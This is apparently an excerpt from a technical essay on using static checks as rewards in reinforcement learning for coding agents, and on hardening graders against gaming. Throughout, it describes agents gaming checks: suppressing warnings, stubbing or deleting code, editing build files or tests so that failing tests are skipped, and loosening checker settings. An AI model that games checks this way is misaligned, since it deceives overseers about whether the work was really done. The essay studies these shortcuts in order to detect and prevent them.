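Hu and colleagues studied why people suppress warnings by examining code changes, writing to developers and analysing student reports. False positives were the most common reason, at 34.4% of cases. In another 26.8%, developers agreed with the warning but chose not to act on it, and in 21.1% the tool had unsuitable settings. However, more than half of the cases came from student projects, where "suppressed" meant that students left a warning unfixed and explained why. All the cases of unsuitable settings came from the students' JavaScript. In the open-source Python projects alone, 31% of cases were false positives and 49% were developers' decisions not to act,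 mostly because the team preferred its own coding conventions.

*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), an earlier study of Java projects, reports a much lower share of false positives than Hu and colleagues, but much of the difference comes from how it defines them. It examined samples of suppressions for the bug finders FindBugs and SpotBugs, and classified only 5% of those in configuration files and 4% of those in code as false positives. It had a separate category for warnings that match the tool's rule but depend on an assumption that is wrong for the code, such as a warning that a class defines equality without a matching hash code when nothing uses the hash code. Counting these as false positives too raises the share to 45% for configuration files and 38% for comments and annotations in code, much closer to Hu and colleagues' result.

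Developers regularly suppress warnings that are correct. Liargkovas and colleagues classified 27% of the suppressions in configuration files and 34% of those in code as technical debt, meaning that the tool had found a real issue and the developers had put off fixing it. Because people do this too, it is harder to attribute an agent's suppression of a correct warning to a reward, but that doesn't justify the suppression.

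In the ten Python projects that Hu and colleagues studied most closely, 50.8% of human-written suppression comments no longer suppressed anything. Some become dangerous again when the code changes, because they hide new warnings. One comment at the top of a file originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different attribute and at least 264 lines away.

### Classifying a warning before acting on it

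CodeCureAgent, which Joos and colleagues ran on 1,000 Java warnings, separates the decision to suppress a warning from the edit. One sub-agent reads the rule's documentation, searches the code, and checks whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking existing behaviour. After it classifies the warning as true or false, a second sub-agent repairs or suppresses the warning.

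This order matters because a suppression comment is much easier to write than a repair, and an agent whose only goal is to remove the warning could always choose the comment. CodeCureAgent has to give a reason first, and it chose to repair 696 of the 1,000 warnings.

But the agent's suppressions were less reliable than its repairs. Joos and colleagues checked one warning for each of 291 rules. The agent was right about 186 of the 191 warnings it classified as real, but only 81 of the 100 it classified as false. The other 19 suppressions hid warnings that deserved a fix. The sample gives rare rules as much weight as common ones, so these figures don't estimate the error rate in everyday use.

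The automatic checks caught almost none of these mistakes. Before accepting an edit, CodeCureAgent builds the project, checks that the warning is gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests. Of 304 suppressions, 303 passed. A suppression comment does not change what the program does, so a wrong suppression passes the build and the tests just as a right one does, and telling them apart requires examining the warning itself.

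Joos and colleagues also told the agent to prefer a comment on a single line to an annotation on a whole method or class. In SonarQube, the comment covers less code but silences every rule on that line, while the annotation silences only the rule it names but can also apply to code added later.

These results apply mainly to maintainability warnings, which made up 87.7% of the sample. Type checkers report fewer matters of taste, and "false positive" hardly applies when a compiler cannot translate a program, because the program will not run whether or not the compiler is right.

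### Four questions for a hard case

The evidence from human and automated suppressions suggests four questions to ask about an edit that clears a diagnostic without repairing the code behind it:

1. Is the diagnostic false, or irrelevant to this code?
2. Does the edit affect as little as possible?
3. Does it give a reason that a reviewer can check?
4. Does the program still do everything that the task requires?

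Some working code cannot satisfy a type checker in its existing form. Python lets a program attach an attribute to a function, for example, but mypy reports an error because its type for the function has no such attribute. Suppose that a plugin reads a currency from `parse_price`, after someone has fixed the function:

```python
parse_price.currency = "USD"  # type: ignore[attr-defined]  # the export plugin reads this
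```

Replacing the function with an object that declares the attribute would clear the mypy error, but it would also change what other code receives. The comment names one error on one line and gives a reason, so it passes all four questions. Naming rules can create the same conflict. One developer told Hu and colleagues that a method kept a name that Pylint flagged because an external library used it.

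The first question is harder when a warning is correct but trivial. A team may reasonably decide that self-explanatory methods don't need documentation, as one did for 21 methods in a project that Hu and colleagues studied. An agent can't assume that its own team would agree. If neither the instructions nor the project's existing practice settles it, the agent should leave the warning visible and mention it.

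A suppression also applies to future code, so its scope matters. Hu and colleagues found 59 suppressions that later hid additional warnings, probably unintentionally. Whole-file comments accounted for 34 of these but only about 6% of the suppressions in the projects' latest code. Single-line comments made up more than half of the suppressions but accounted for only four of the 59.

A stated reason helps only if the reviewer checks it. The agents in Matter's logs gave fluent but wrong reasons for fabricating packages. "The export plugin reads this" is a more useful reason than "false positive" because the reviewer can open the plugin to check it.

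The fourth question is enough to judge most deletions. Removing the unused `import os` from `prices.py` passes it. Deletion can also be the whole task. Mao and colleagues describe an agent that removed the code for more than 100 obsolete experiments. But code is unused only if nothing in the entire program needs it, and a checker may analyze only part of the program. SonarQube flagged the Java field as unused even though Lombok needed it, so the right response was to suppress the warning and keep the field.

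Changing a test can also be right. Joos and colleagues describe a repair that made a program print the correct line endings for each operating system. A test that simulated Windows then failed because it split the output as though every system used the same line ending. The agent changed the test to accept both line endings, so it still checked what it was meant to check. By contrast, when SetupX changed the expected value in a test to match its invented key, the test no longer checked anything useful.

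| Edit | What decides it | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress mypy's complaint about `parse_price.currency`, with a reason | The code works and the comment covers one error | Yes |
| Suppress mypy's complaint that the original `parse_price` returns text | The diagnostic is true and the function is wrong | No |
| Delete the unused `import os` | Nothing needs it | Yes |
| Delete the field that Lombok uses | The program breaks without it | No, suppress the warning |
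| Turn off a rule for the whole project because of one false positive | The edit hides later warnings elsewhere | No, suppress it on that line |
| Replace an unavailable package so that the tests pass | The program lacks behaviour that it needs | No, report the problem |

The last case depends on what the user asked for. If the user wants to test only the code around the package, a clearly labelled stand-in may be right. But if the user wants a working installation, no edit the agent can make passes the fourth question, and the agent should leave the check failing and explain why.

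## Should a static check be a goal, a gate or a shaping term?

Whether a trained agent leaves a check failing and reports the problem depends partly on how much reward it loses by doing so. That loss depends on how the developer combines the static check with the tests. Let C be 1 if the final program passes the check and 0 otherwise, and let T be 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. With a small weight w, the three designs are:

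    goal:     R = C
    gate:     R = C × T
    shaping:  R = T + w × C

The table scores four rollouts with w set to 0.1.

| Rollout | C | T | Goal | Gate | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Correct solution with one suppression | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Stub | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Honest attempt that does not compile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The goal reward gives a stub the same score as a correct solution. The gate gives both the stub and the honest attempt zero, and the shaping term scores the stub slightly higher than the honest attempt. All three designs give the suppressed solution the same score as the clean one, because C records only whether the checker reported anything.

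If these four rollouts formed a GRPO group, the stub's advantage would be +0.58 under the goal reward, −1.00 under the gate and −0.90 under the shaping term. The gate and the shaping term are nearly equivalent in this group because it contains correct programs. If the group held only the stub and the honest attempt, the gate would produce no update. The shaping term would give the stub an advantage of +1 and the honest attempt −1, however small w was, because group normalisation removes the scale.

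### What a gate leaves open

A compile gate adds little to a pass-or-fail test reward, because a program that does not build cannot pass its tests and already scores 0. The gate matters more when a broken build stops only some of the tests. Suppose a project has ten tests, two of them fail, and an agent deletes the module those two tests use. If the two tests no longer load and the grader divides passes by the number of tests that ran, the score rises from 8 out of 10 to 8 out of 8.

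*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) closes this gap with its grading rule. The benchmark gives coding agents chains of 5 to 15 dependent steps on one codebase and grades each step separately. A step scores zero if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or if grading exceeds its time limit. The check on the number of cases matters as much as the build check, because a project can still build after an agent has deleted part of it.

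Type checkers and linters are different because code can often run correctly while a diagnostic remains. A correct solution with one visible lint warning has a C of 0 and a T of 1, so it earns 0 under the gate and 1.0 under the shaping term. Adding a suppression comment raises these rewards to 1 and 1.1. The comment therefore adds ten times as much reward under the gate, although the gate is usually the stricter design. If the warning is a false positive, the gate also withholds all reward from correct code until the model silences the checker.

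Zeng and colleagues found a version of this problem in their own grader. In some of their tasks, the agent upgrades an old application to newer releases of its framework and has to remove outdated calls that produce deprecation warnings. When they attacked an early version of the grader, they passed the deprecation check by turning off the warnings in the application's configuration. The final version captures the warnings inside the running program, where the configuration cannot hide them.

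Deletion can also pass a gate if the tests don't cover the deleted code. Suppose the tests for `prices.py` call `parse_price` and `line_total` but never `invoice`. An agent could repair `parse_price`, replace the body of `invoice` with `raise NotImplementedError`, and pass both mypy and the tests. It would earn a reward of 1, the same as an agent that repaired everything. If attempts to repair `invoice` succeed 90% of the time, an agent that tries to repair it earns 0.9 on average, less than one that stubs it out.

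Better coverage would remove that advantage, but tests have weaknesses that no static check addresses. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reports that 28.57% of a model's attempts across three software benchmarks passed the tests but triggered a monitor for shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. Another 40.22% passed without triggering it, so about two in five passes were suspect. A compile or lint gate would have let most of those through if the copied code was clean.

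### When nothing gets through

A gate makes success rarer, which is a problem for a model that seldom succeeds. For the 7B model that Yao and colleagues trained, a mypy gate would at first have withheld the reward from more than four-fifths of its correct programs. That gives the model a strong incentive to write code that passes the type check, but it also leaves more groups in which every rollout scores zero.

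GRPO gets no training signal from a group of samples that contains no success. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no success. If only half of the successful programs also pass the linter, a lint gate raises that share to about 82%.

Multi-step SWE shows how common this could be on long tasks. Zeng and colleagues ran nine models four times on each of 69 tasks, and every run by every model failed on 38 of them. If the training reward were for solving the whole task, each model would get four rewards of zero on each of those 38 tasks. Scoring the steps separately helps a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, solved the whole task in 18.5% of its runs but passed 56.8% of its steps.

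In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) recommends a hard gate only once the model sometimes succeeds. Before that, Verma suggests a gate that opens gradually, along with small rewards that do not depend on success, such as one for a valid tool call.

Verma also puts the gate in a different place. In the usual lint gate, the check decides whether the tests pay. In Verma's rule, success on the main task decides whether the smaller rewards pay:

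    R = T + w × T × C

A stub now earns 0, and a correct program with a visible warning earns 1.0 instead of nothing. A suppression comment adds only 0.1. Verma adopted a rule of this form after training a search agent on a plain sum of rewards. The agent improved on the smaller terms, including the cost of its searches, but its answers became less accurate.

This rule still rewards suppressions on easy tasks. If all eight rollouts pass the tests and four have no visible warnings, those four get a reward of 1.1 and the others get 1.0, which group normalisation turns into advantages of +1 and −1. A suppression comment that adds 0.1 to the reward then gets as large an update as if it added 1. If the developer counts suppression comments as failures of C, the update favours real repairs instead.

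When T is the share of tests passed, a developer must also choose whether to give the bonus only above a threshold or multiply it by T. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares similar choices when training models to write shorter answers. Multiplying the two reward terms matched ordinary GRPO on the main reward, while several hard thresholds did worse and made answers too short. The experiment did not involve code, but it gives some reason to prefer multiplication over a threshold.

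### Paying for partial progress

A shaping term provides a signal when a gate would not, but the model may collect it instead of finishing the task. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B model to fix issues in real repositories. A patch that passed the tests scored 10 points, a failing patch 0, an empty patch −1, and a run that submitted nothing −2. Each turn could also earn up to 0.4 for a well-formed action, a tool call that ran and a suitable choice of tool.

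With a limit of 15 turns, an agent could collect up to 6 points just by calling tools. When Sun and colleagues summed all the rewards, the share of runs that submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps. The model learned to repeat a text-search command until it ran out of turns.

They then withheld the turn rewards unless the agent had submitted a non-empty patch. The submission rate rose to 93.8% after 75 steps, but only 22.4% of runs had changed the repository before submitting. About 71% of runs therefore submitted an empty patch, which scores one point higher than submitting nothing. The model solved 0.2% of the tasks both before and after this training. The gate prevented the collapse, but the experiment gives no evidence that it helped the model write working fixes. The turn rewards covered tool use, not compilation, so a compile bonus might behave differently.

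*RLPF*, the project that trains models to write fast code, uses smaller steps and pays each one only once:

    R = −0.05   if there is no code to extract
    R =  0.00   if the code does not compile
    R = +0.05   if it compiles but crashes
    R = +0.10   if it runs but gives the wrong output
    R ≥ +0.15   if it is correct

A correct program earns at least 0.15, and up to 1.26 if it is fast, so it always outranks a failed one. But a stub that returns a constant still earns 0.10, and whether that beats an honest attempt depends on how much correct programs usually earn. Suppose that every failed honest attempt fails to compile and scores 0. If correct programs are slow and earn only 0.15, the stub does better on average until the model's pass rate reaches 67%. If they beat the baseline and close half of the gap to an expert's running time, they earn 0.66, and the break-even pass rate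 falls to about 15%.

The evidence for the ladder is unclear. On 306 test tasks, the full reward produced correct programs 54.6% of the time, compared with 39.5% without the ladder. But a plain correctness reward, which also has no ladder, reached 50.0%. Removing either of two small speed bonuses, which failed programs never receive, also lowered the rate to about 40%. All runs used the same seed. The 15-point drop is large, but it is hard to credit to the ladder when similar drops followed unrelated changes.

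Partial credit may also speed up training without changing the final result. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes a 32B model that earned partial credit for passing more of the tests. Its reward rose more smoothly, but its final solve rate was no better than with a pass-or-fail reward.

Yang and colleagues give a general condition for keeping partial rewards under control. Their algorithm, BoT-GRPO, assigns each token of a rollout the reward:

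    r = w_g × G + w_s × S

G, the main reward, is the outcome of the whole rollout, and S is a local signal, such as a penalty for code near a compiler error. S must stay between −B and B, and w_g must be much larger than w_s × B, so that a policy that does much worse on the main reward also does worse on the combined reward. In the mathematics experiments, w_g is 3, w_s is 0.5 and B is 1. Leaving aside a separate term for formatting, a wrong answer earns at most 0.5 and a right one at least 2.5.

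Yang and colleagues call this a weak guarantee, and it does not hold when every rollout in a group fails. G is then the same for all of them, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Only the local signal is left, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels w_s. They argue that training still makes a failed rollout less likely whatever its local scores, but this happens only if the group contains a better one.

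*Mosaic* (2026), a method for training agents across several sessions, removes the positive shaping signals and keeps the negative ones when every rollout in a group has failed. With a compile check, this would discourage code that does not compile without directly encouraging stubs. But lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others, so stubs could still become somewhat more common.

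### Shaping without changing the best policy

The best-known guarantee for shaping comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give each state of the task a number, called its potential and written Φ. For a coding agent, the state includes the repository as it stands after each edit. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of:

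    F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less, or equally if γ is 1. The theorem is that adding F to every step leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the developer chooses. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the task.

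The theorem works because the terms cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes out the sum for an episode of n steps:

    total shaping = γⁿ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

All rollouts of a task start in the same state, so the second term is the same for all of them. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1. Coding tasks end, so the final potential remains in the total. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step cancels the potential added by the step before it. No step follows the last one to cancel its potential, so the final state must have a potential of zero.

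A bonus for a final program that compiles breaks this rule. Suppose Φ is 0.1 when the repository compiles and 0 when it does not, and γ is 1. An agent that starts with a broken build earns 0.1 for getting it to compile and loses 0.1 if it breaks the build again. If the final state keeps its potential, the total is 0.1 × C, which is the shaping term in the first table. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the bonus is harmless. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) confirms that the best policy can change when episodes end in states with different potentials.

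Zhang's reward for removing diagnostics has the same problem. Its potential is −0.5 for each remaining diagnostic, and the total reward depends on how many are left at the end. Setting the final potential to zero requires a correction at the end of the episode. The table shows the result for the two type errors in `prices.py`.

| Rollout | Errors left | Reward for edits | Final correction | Total |
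|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs both functions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Stubs both functions | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Repairs one function | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Changes nothing | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Potential-based shaping adds the same total to every rollout, so only the tests can separate them. Stubbing no longer earns extra reward from the shaping, but neither does fixing a diagnostic. The shaping has no effect if GRPO scores a rollout by its total reward, or if the model writes a whole program in one step. It can help only an algorithm that learns from rewards at individual steps.

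*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* also notes the drawback that, when the final potential is zero, every episode that misses the goal can end up with the same return. Its method gives up the guarantee to speed up learning. Developers who add a compile bonus make the same tradeoff, often without saying so.

Learning from individual steps is also risky. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards even though the theorem holds for the whole return. Wang's household agents collapsed under a reward of this kind.

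### Fading the bonus out

A developer could instead pay for compiling early in training and withdraw the payment as the model starts to pass tests. For example, the weight could be:

    w = 0.1 × (1 − share of recent rollouts that pass the tests)

Research on other reinforcement learning problems offers some support. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced an algorithm called PIES. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), PIES gradually reduces the shaping reward so that the policies that were optimal under the original reward are optimal again by the end of training.

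There is little direct evidence for code. *QiMeng-CRUX* halves the weight of its compile reward early in training, but does so on a fixed schedule and never removes the reward. No published work seems to compare a compile bonus that fades as test success rises with one that stays.

Under GRPO, a smaller weight may not reduce the bonus's effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With the formula above, w is 0.095 when 5% of rollouts pass and 0.01 when 90% pass, but in a group where every rollout fails its tests, both weights give a stub almost the same advantage. The bonus therefore keeps its full influence on the hardest tasks until w reaches zero. A developer could avoid this by applying the bonus to a shrinking fraction of groups, or by using Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation.

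The bonus can also be removed too late. If the model already stubs a task every time by then, every rollout fails the tests and scores zero, so the reward provides no signal for changing this behavior. The guarantee for PIES covers which policy is best under the final reward, not whether training will find it.

### When passing the check is nearly the whole task

The usual advice is to use static checks as gates or shaping terms and never as goals. Proof checking is the clearest exception. A proof assistant such as Lean checks that a proof follows from accepted rules, and it does this without running a program on test cases. Here is a small theorem, which says that adding a whole number to itself gives an even number:

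```lean
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, much as mypy accepts a Python function that raises `NotImplementedError`. A model could also declare the result as a new axiom, a statement that Lean takes as true without proof, and then cite it:

```lean
axiom shortcut : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k

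theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  shortcut n
```

Lean's command `#print axioms double_even` exposes both tricks, because it lists every axiom that the theorem depends on and treats `sorry` as one of them. A scoring program can therefore accept only proofs whose axioms are all on an approved list. If it also supplies the theorem and prevents the model from editing the statement or its definitions, R = C is a sensible reward. The proof may be ugly or very long, but it will still prove the theorem.

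Lean also rejects the stubs that ordinary type checkers accept. In Lean, a theorem's statement acts as a type and its proof as a value of that type, but code that just throws an exception or loops forever does not count as a proof.

Fixing the statement to be proved matters as much as the checker. The models in *FormaRL* could game Lean's syntax check because they wrote the statements themselves. Even with a fixed statement, a proof reward can be hard to learn from if few attempts produce a valid proof.

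The theorem also has to cover everything that people care about. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) examined Axon, a compiler that a coding agent wrote under human supervision. Lean proofs establish that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning, according to a fixed definition of what each program should do. The proofs do not cover the code that reads source text or prints assembly. They also rely on a formal model of the processor, which could be wrong.

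Rinard tested these parts on random inputs, for instance by comparing the model's predictions with the processor's behaviour. Most of the early inputs exposed a defect or a rejected optimisation, but after a modest number of repairs, new inputs exposed none of these problems. Rinard concludes that the agent had left isolated bugs and had not tailored the compiler to its few development benchmarks. Because Rinard inspected finished software and didn't run a training experiment, the results don't show how a model would behave if proofs were its reward.

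Axon also shows that a correct specification can be incomplete. A checker accepts an optimisation if the new program still behaves like the old one, so an optimiser that changes nothing always passes. If passing were the only reward, doing nothing would be the safest strategy, so the developer would need a separate reward for speed.

Adding types to old JavaScript is a similar case. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes agents that add type annotations until TypeScript's checker reports no errors. After each edit, the system compiles the code to plain JavaScript, compares the result with the original output, and alerts the agent to any difference in what would run. Compilation removes types and comments, so an edit that only adds annotations passes this comparison, but one that deletes a function or replaces it with a stub fails.

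The agents cleared all 633 initial type errors in two company projects with 81,000 lines of code. This took 20 minutes and cost about $25, compared with a working day for an experienced developer. Comparing the compiled programs did not prevent suppressions, because a suppression comment also leaves the compiled program unchanged. The agents added about 409 suppressions, of which Pohle judged 383 necessary and 26 avoidable.

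The rule itself makes many of the suppressions necessary. Fixing a real bug revealed by a type error changes the compiled program, so the agent has to suppress the error and mark it for a person to review. In Python, wrapping the result of `parse_price` in `float(...)` would fail an equivalent comparison, although it is the correct repair. The rule therefore suits a task that consists only of adding types. Even then, a reward based on it would need to limit suppressions and escape types, because an agent could otherwise suppress all 633 errors and get full marks.

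Proof checking and AgenticTyper both have a fixed reference that the model did not write. For proof checking it is the theorem, and for AgenticTyper it is the original compiled program. An empty answer fails because it does not match the reference. There are also only a few ways to cheat in proof checking, and Lean can report all of them. An ordinary build has no such reference, since the compiler isn't given a list of the functions the user wanted. Most checkers also accept suppressions by design.

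These conditions make a goal reward safer, but they may not always be necessary. Ouyang and colleagues trained DiffuCoder on Pylint scores alone, and it did well even though Pylint meets neither condition. That result is only weak support for using a linter as the goal on a large repository.

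## How can the checks be made harder to game?

An ordinary repository has no fixed theorem to compare an answer with, so protection has to come mostly from the grader, the program that runs the checks and computes the reward. A grader can apply several defences in turn, from simple settings to tests and trained detectors. Each blocks particular shortcuts but can also penalize honest work.

### Running the checker out of the agent's reach

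The grader should run the checks itself, with its own settings, fixed tool versions and its own list of files, so that an agent can't raise its score by loosening the checker configuration. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such an arrangement for a coding model, in which the grader takes only the agent's patch and tests it in a separate environment. If an agent replaced the mypy program on its own machine with a script that always prints "Success", its score would not change.

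The patch itself may still contain a new `mypy.ini`, so the grader also has to say which settings it wants:

```
mypy --config-file=/grader/mypy.ini prices.py shop.py
ruff check --isolated --select E,F prices.py shop.py
eslint --config /grader/eslint.config.js --no-ignore --max-warnings 0 src/
```

The first command makes mypy read the grader's configuration file instead of looking for one in the repository. It also lists the files to check because, according to mypy's command-line documentation, an `exclude` pattern has no effect on a file that the command names explicitly. In the second command, `--isolated` makes Ruff ignore every configuration file.

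ESLint's *Command Line Interface Reference* describes several options that can make lint checks harder to game. `--config` makes ESLint use a specified configuration file instead of searching for the project's, and `--no-ignore` makes it check files that the project excludes. `--max-warnings 0` makes it fail on any warning, which it doesn't normally do. ESLint can keep a list of accepted violations in a suppressions file, so the grader should use `--suppressions-location` to point to its own copy.

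These measures also penalise agents for legitimate changes. An agent that upgrades a framework may have to edit the build file, and one that removes an obsolete module will fail a check that expects a fixed list of files. The developer can allow for this by recording which settings and files the reference solution changes. Reflection AI's graders reject "unauthorized" changes to the settings that select tests, and presumably allow authorised ones.

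### Ignoring or counting suppressions

Even if the grader supplies the configuration, an agent can write suppression comments in the source code, but some tools can ignore them. ESLint's `--no-inline-config` stops comments from changing any rule, and Ruff's `--ignore-noqa` disregards `# noqa`. In Rust, a grader can set a lint to `forbid`, for example with `-F unused_variables`, and the compiler then rejects any attempt to allow it again. Forbidding `unsafe_code` rules out `transmute`, which needs an unsafe block, but it also rules out some legitimate low-level code.

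Mypy has no equivalent option, and its documentation warns that even strict mode catches type errors only if nobody uses a type-ignore comment or a cast. A grader can instead make a copy of each file without the comments and run:

```
mypy --shadow-file prices.py clean/prices.py prices.py
```

Mypy then reads the clean copy but reports any errors under the original name. The copy must also leave out comments that begin with `# mypy:`, since these override command-line options.

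Suppression comments are hard to count reliably. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* lists many forms, including `#NOQA` in capitals and without a space, `# ruff: ignore[...]`, `# ruff: file-ignore[...]` and `# flake8: noqa`. A `# ruff: disable[...]` comment with no matching `enable` covers the rest of its block, so one comment can hide a rule's findings on hundreds of lines. An agent can also add comments automatically with `ruff check --add-noqa`, which puts one on every line that has a finding.

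It is better to count the diagnostics that the comments hide. The grader runs the checker once normally and once with suppressions ignored, and takes the difference:

    H = diagnostics with suppressions ignored − diagnostics reported normally

In the original `prices.py`, both counts are 3 and H is 0. After an agent adds the three suppression comments, the normal count falls to 0 and H rises to 3, so a penalty on the increase in H cancels the gain. Stale comments, which no longer hide anything, don't affect H. If a grader counted comments instead, an agent could delete a stale one and add a new one without changing the total.

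This defence is hardest on correct code that the checker wrongly flags. One remedy is to require a written justification for every suppression, as open-nudge's linter *noqaexplain* does for tools including Ruff, ESLint and Rust's linter Clippy. But an automatic check for a reason cannot verify that the reason is true, and a model in training could learn to write a plausible sentence each time. If the task has a reference solution, the grader can run the checker on it with suppressions ignored and allow any diagnostics that it reports. An agent that solves the task differently may still need a suppression that the reference does not.

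### Comparing the code before and after

To find deleted functions and stubs, the grader can parse the repository before and after the agent's work and compare the modules, public functions, signatures and bodies. Counting suppressions would miss these changes.

| Difference | Shortcut it may reveal | Honest edit that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| A module is missing | The agent deleted code that did not build | The agent merged two modules |
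| A public function is missing | The agent deleted a function with errors | The agent renamed or moved it |
| A body is now empty, only raises an exception or returns a constant | A stub | An abstract method, or a feature that the task retires |
| New `Any`, casts or missing annotations | The agent turned off type checking for a value | Code that reads data of unknown shape |
| Code other than imports under `if TYPE_CHECKING` | The checker and the interpreter see different code | A class that exists only to describe a type |
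| A new `.pyi` file beside a module | Mypy no longer reads the module | A library that publishes its interface |

Two mypy options can help detect when an agent weakens type checking. `--disallow-any-explicit` reports uses of `Any` in annotations. `--any-exprs-report` counts the expressions whose type is Any, so it also picks up values that lost their type because an agent deleted an annotation such as `: str`. That count also rises with legitimate code, such as calls to Python's own function for reading JSON, which returns Any. Neither option reports `cast(float, ...)`, so the grader has to check for new casts separately.

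An automatic score of zero is too harsh for most of these differences, because each has an innocent explanation. The exception is a change to an interface that the task specifies in advance. If `shop.py` has to keep importing `invoice`, the grader can safely reject a patch in which `invoice` is missing or empty.

Because this kind of comparison checks only the form of the code, it can detect a function that returns a constant, but not a longer one that returns the same wrong answer after pointless arithmetic.

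### Checking behaviour with tests and coverage

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built to catch agents that delete what they cannot fix. The agents upgrade Java projects from version 8 of the Java Development Kit (JDK) to version 17 or 21, which can break code that relies on old libraries or on Java's internals. May and colleagues started with 30,000 popular repositories and kept 228 that build and pass their tests on JDK 8 but fail on JDK 17. Each repository's tests had to run at least half of its lines, because tests cannot check code they do not run.

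A migration has to pass three gates:

1. The project compiles on the new version.
2. All the original tests pass without modification.
3. Line coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

To choose the limit for the third gate, May and colleagues classified 50 migration attempts as either legitimate or reward hacking. Legitimate changes lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop above 5 points came from reward hacking. Many hacks stayed below 5 points, where coverage alone could not distinguish them from legitimate changes, so the gate catches large deletions but misses many small ones.

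The table shows the share of the 228 projects that remained after each gate in the move to JDK 17. The models are now old and their scores are only of historical interest, but the differences between the columns are still informative. OpenRewrite is a conventional tool that applies fixed rules.

| Model or tool | Compiles | Also passes tests | Also keeps coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% |
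| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% |
| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash would have received a reward for compiling on 79.8% of the projects, although it fully succeeded on only 52.3%. More than half of that gap comes from failed tests, which are often honest failures. The rest is more suspicious, because about one in six of the migrations that passed the tests then failed the coverage check. None of the migrations by OpenRewrite, which cannot improvise shortcuts, failed the coverage check, but only 16 reached it.

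May and colleagues describe three cases, including the following two. In DaisyDiff, two tests failed on JDK 17, and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the build file to exclude them. In native-lib-loader, GPT-4.1 changed a test so that it would be skipped on newer versions of Java. The prompt included an instruction not to delete or comment out tests, and both agents technically followed it.

The third case is less clear. After o3-mini upgraded a project called ddd-leaven-v2, the shipment-tracking component failed whenever it ran. The application caught and logged the exception, so the test still passed and the agent stopped there. May and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but the agent may have missed the message. Either way, the drop in coverage exposed a fault that the tests did not.

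A grader could have caught the first two edits without measuring coverage, by restoring the original test files and checking how many tests ran, as Zeng and colleagues do. Restoring the build file as well would not work here, because upgrading a Java project usually means changing that file.

Another weakness is that coverage is a percentage, so deleting tested code may lower it only slightly or even raise it. If a project has 1,000 lines and its tests run 600 of them, coverage is 60%. If an agent then deletes a 100-line module that the tests ran in full, along with its tests, coverage becomes 500 out of 900, or 55.6%, and the drop of 4.4 points is within the limit. If the tests had run only 60 lines of that module, coverage would stay at 60%, and if they had run fewer, it would rise. The second gate should catch the missing tests, but if an agent gets around it, the third may not catch the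 deletion. Counting how many of the originally covered lines still run would reveal the deletion in all these cases, but it would also flag more honest refactoring.

A developer can also test the grader before training begins. For its tasks in a command-line terminal, Reflection AI required a script with the reference solution to score 1 in all five attempts, and a script that does nothing to score 0 every time. For some of its software tasks, an agent lists the requirements that follow from the task description before it sees the hidden tests. It then checks whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to write incomplete solutions that pass. On `prices.py`, this procedure should reveal that no test calls `invoice`. For static checks, a developer could also try a script that stubs every function that has a diagnostic, and another that deletes every file that has one.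 If either script scores higher than an honest attempt that does not compile, training could reinforce that stubbing or deletion.

### Judges that read the diff

When a patch passes the tests, Reflection AI has a language model read the submitted code and the grader for signs of reward hacking. If the model classifies the patch as a successful hack, the patch gets no reward. This method can catch shortcuts that no rule covers, but it depends on how well the model recognises them.

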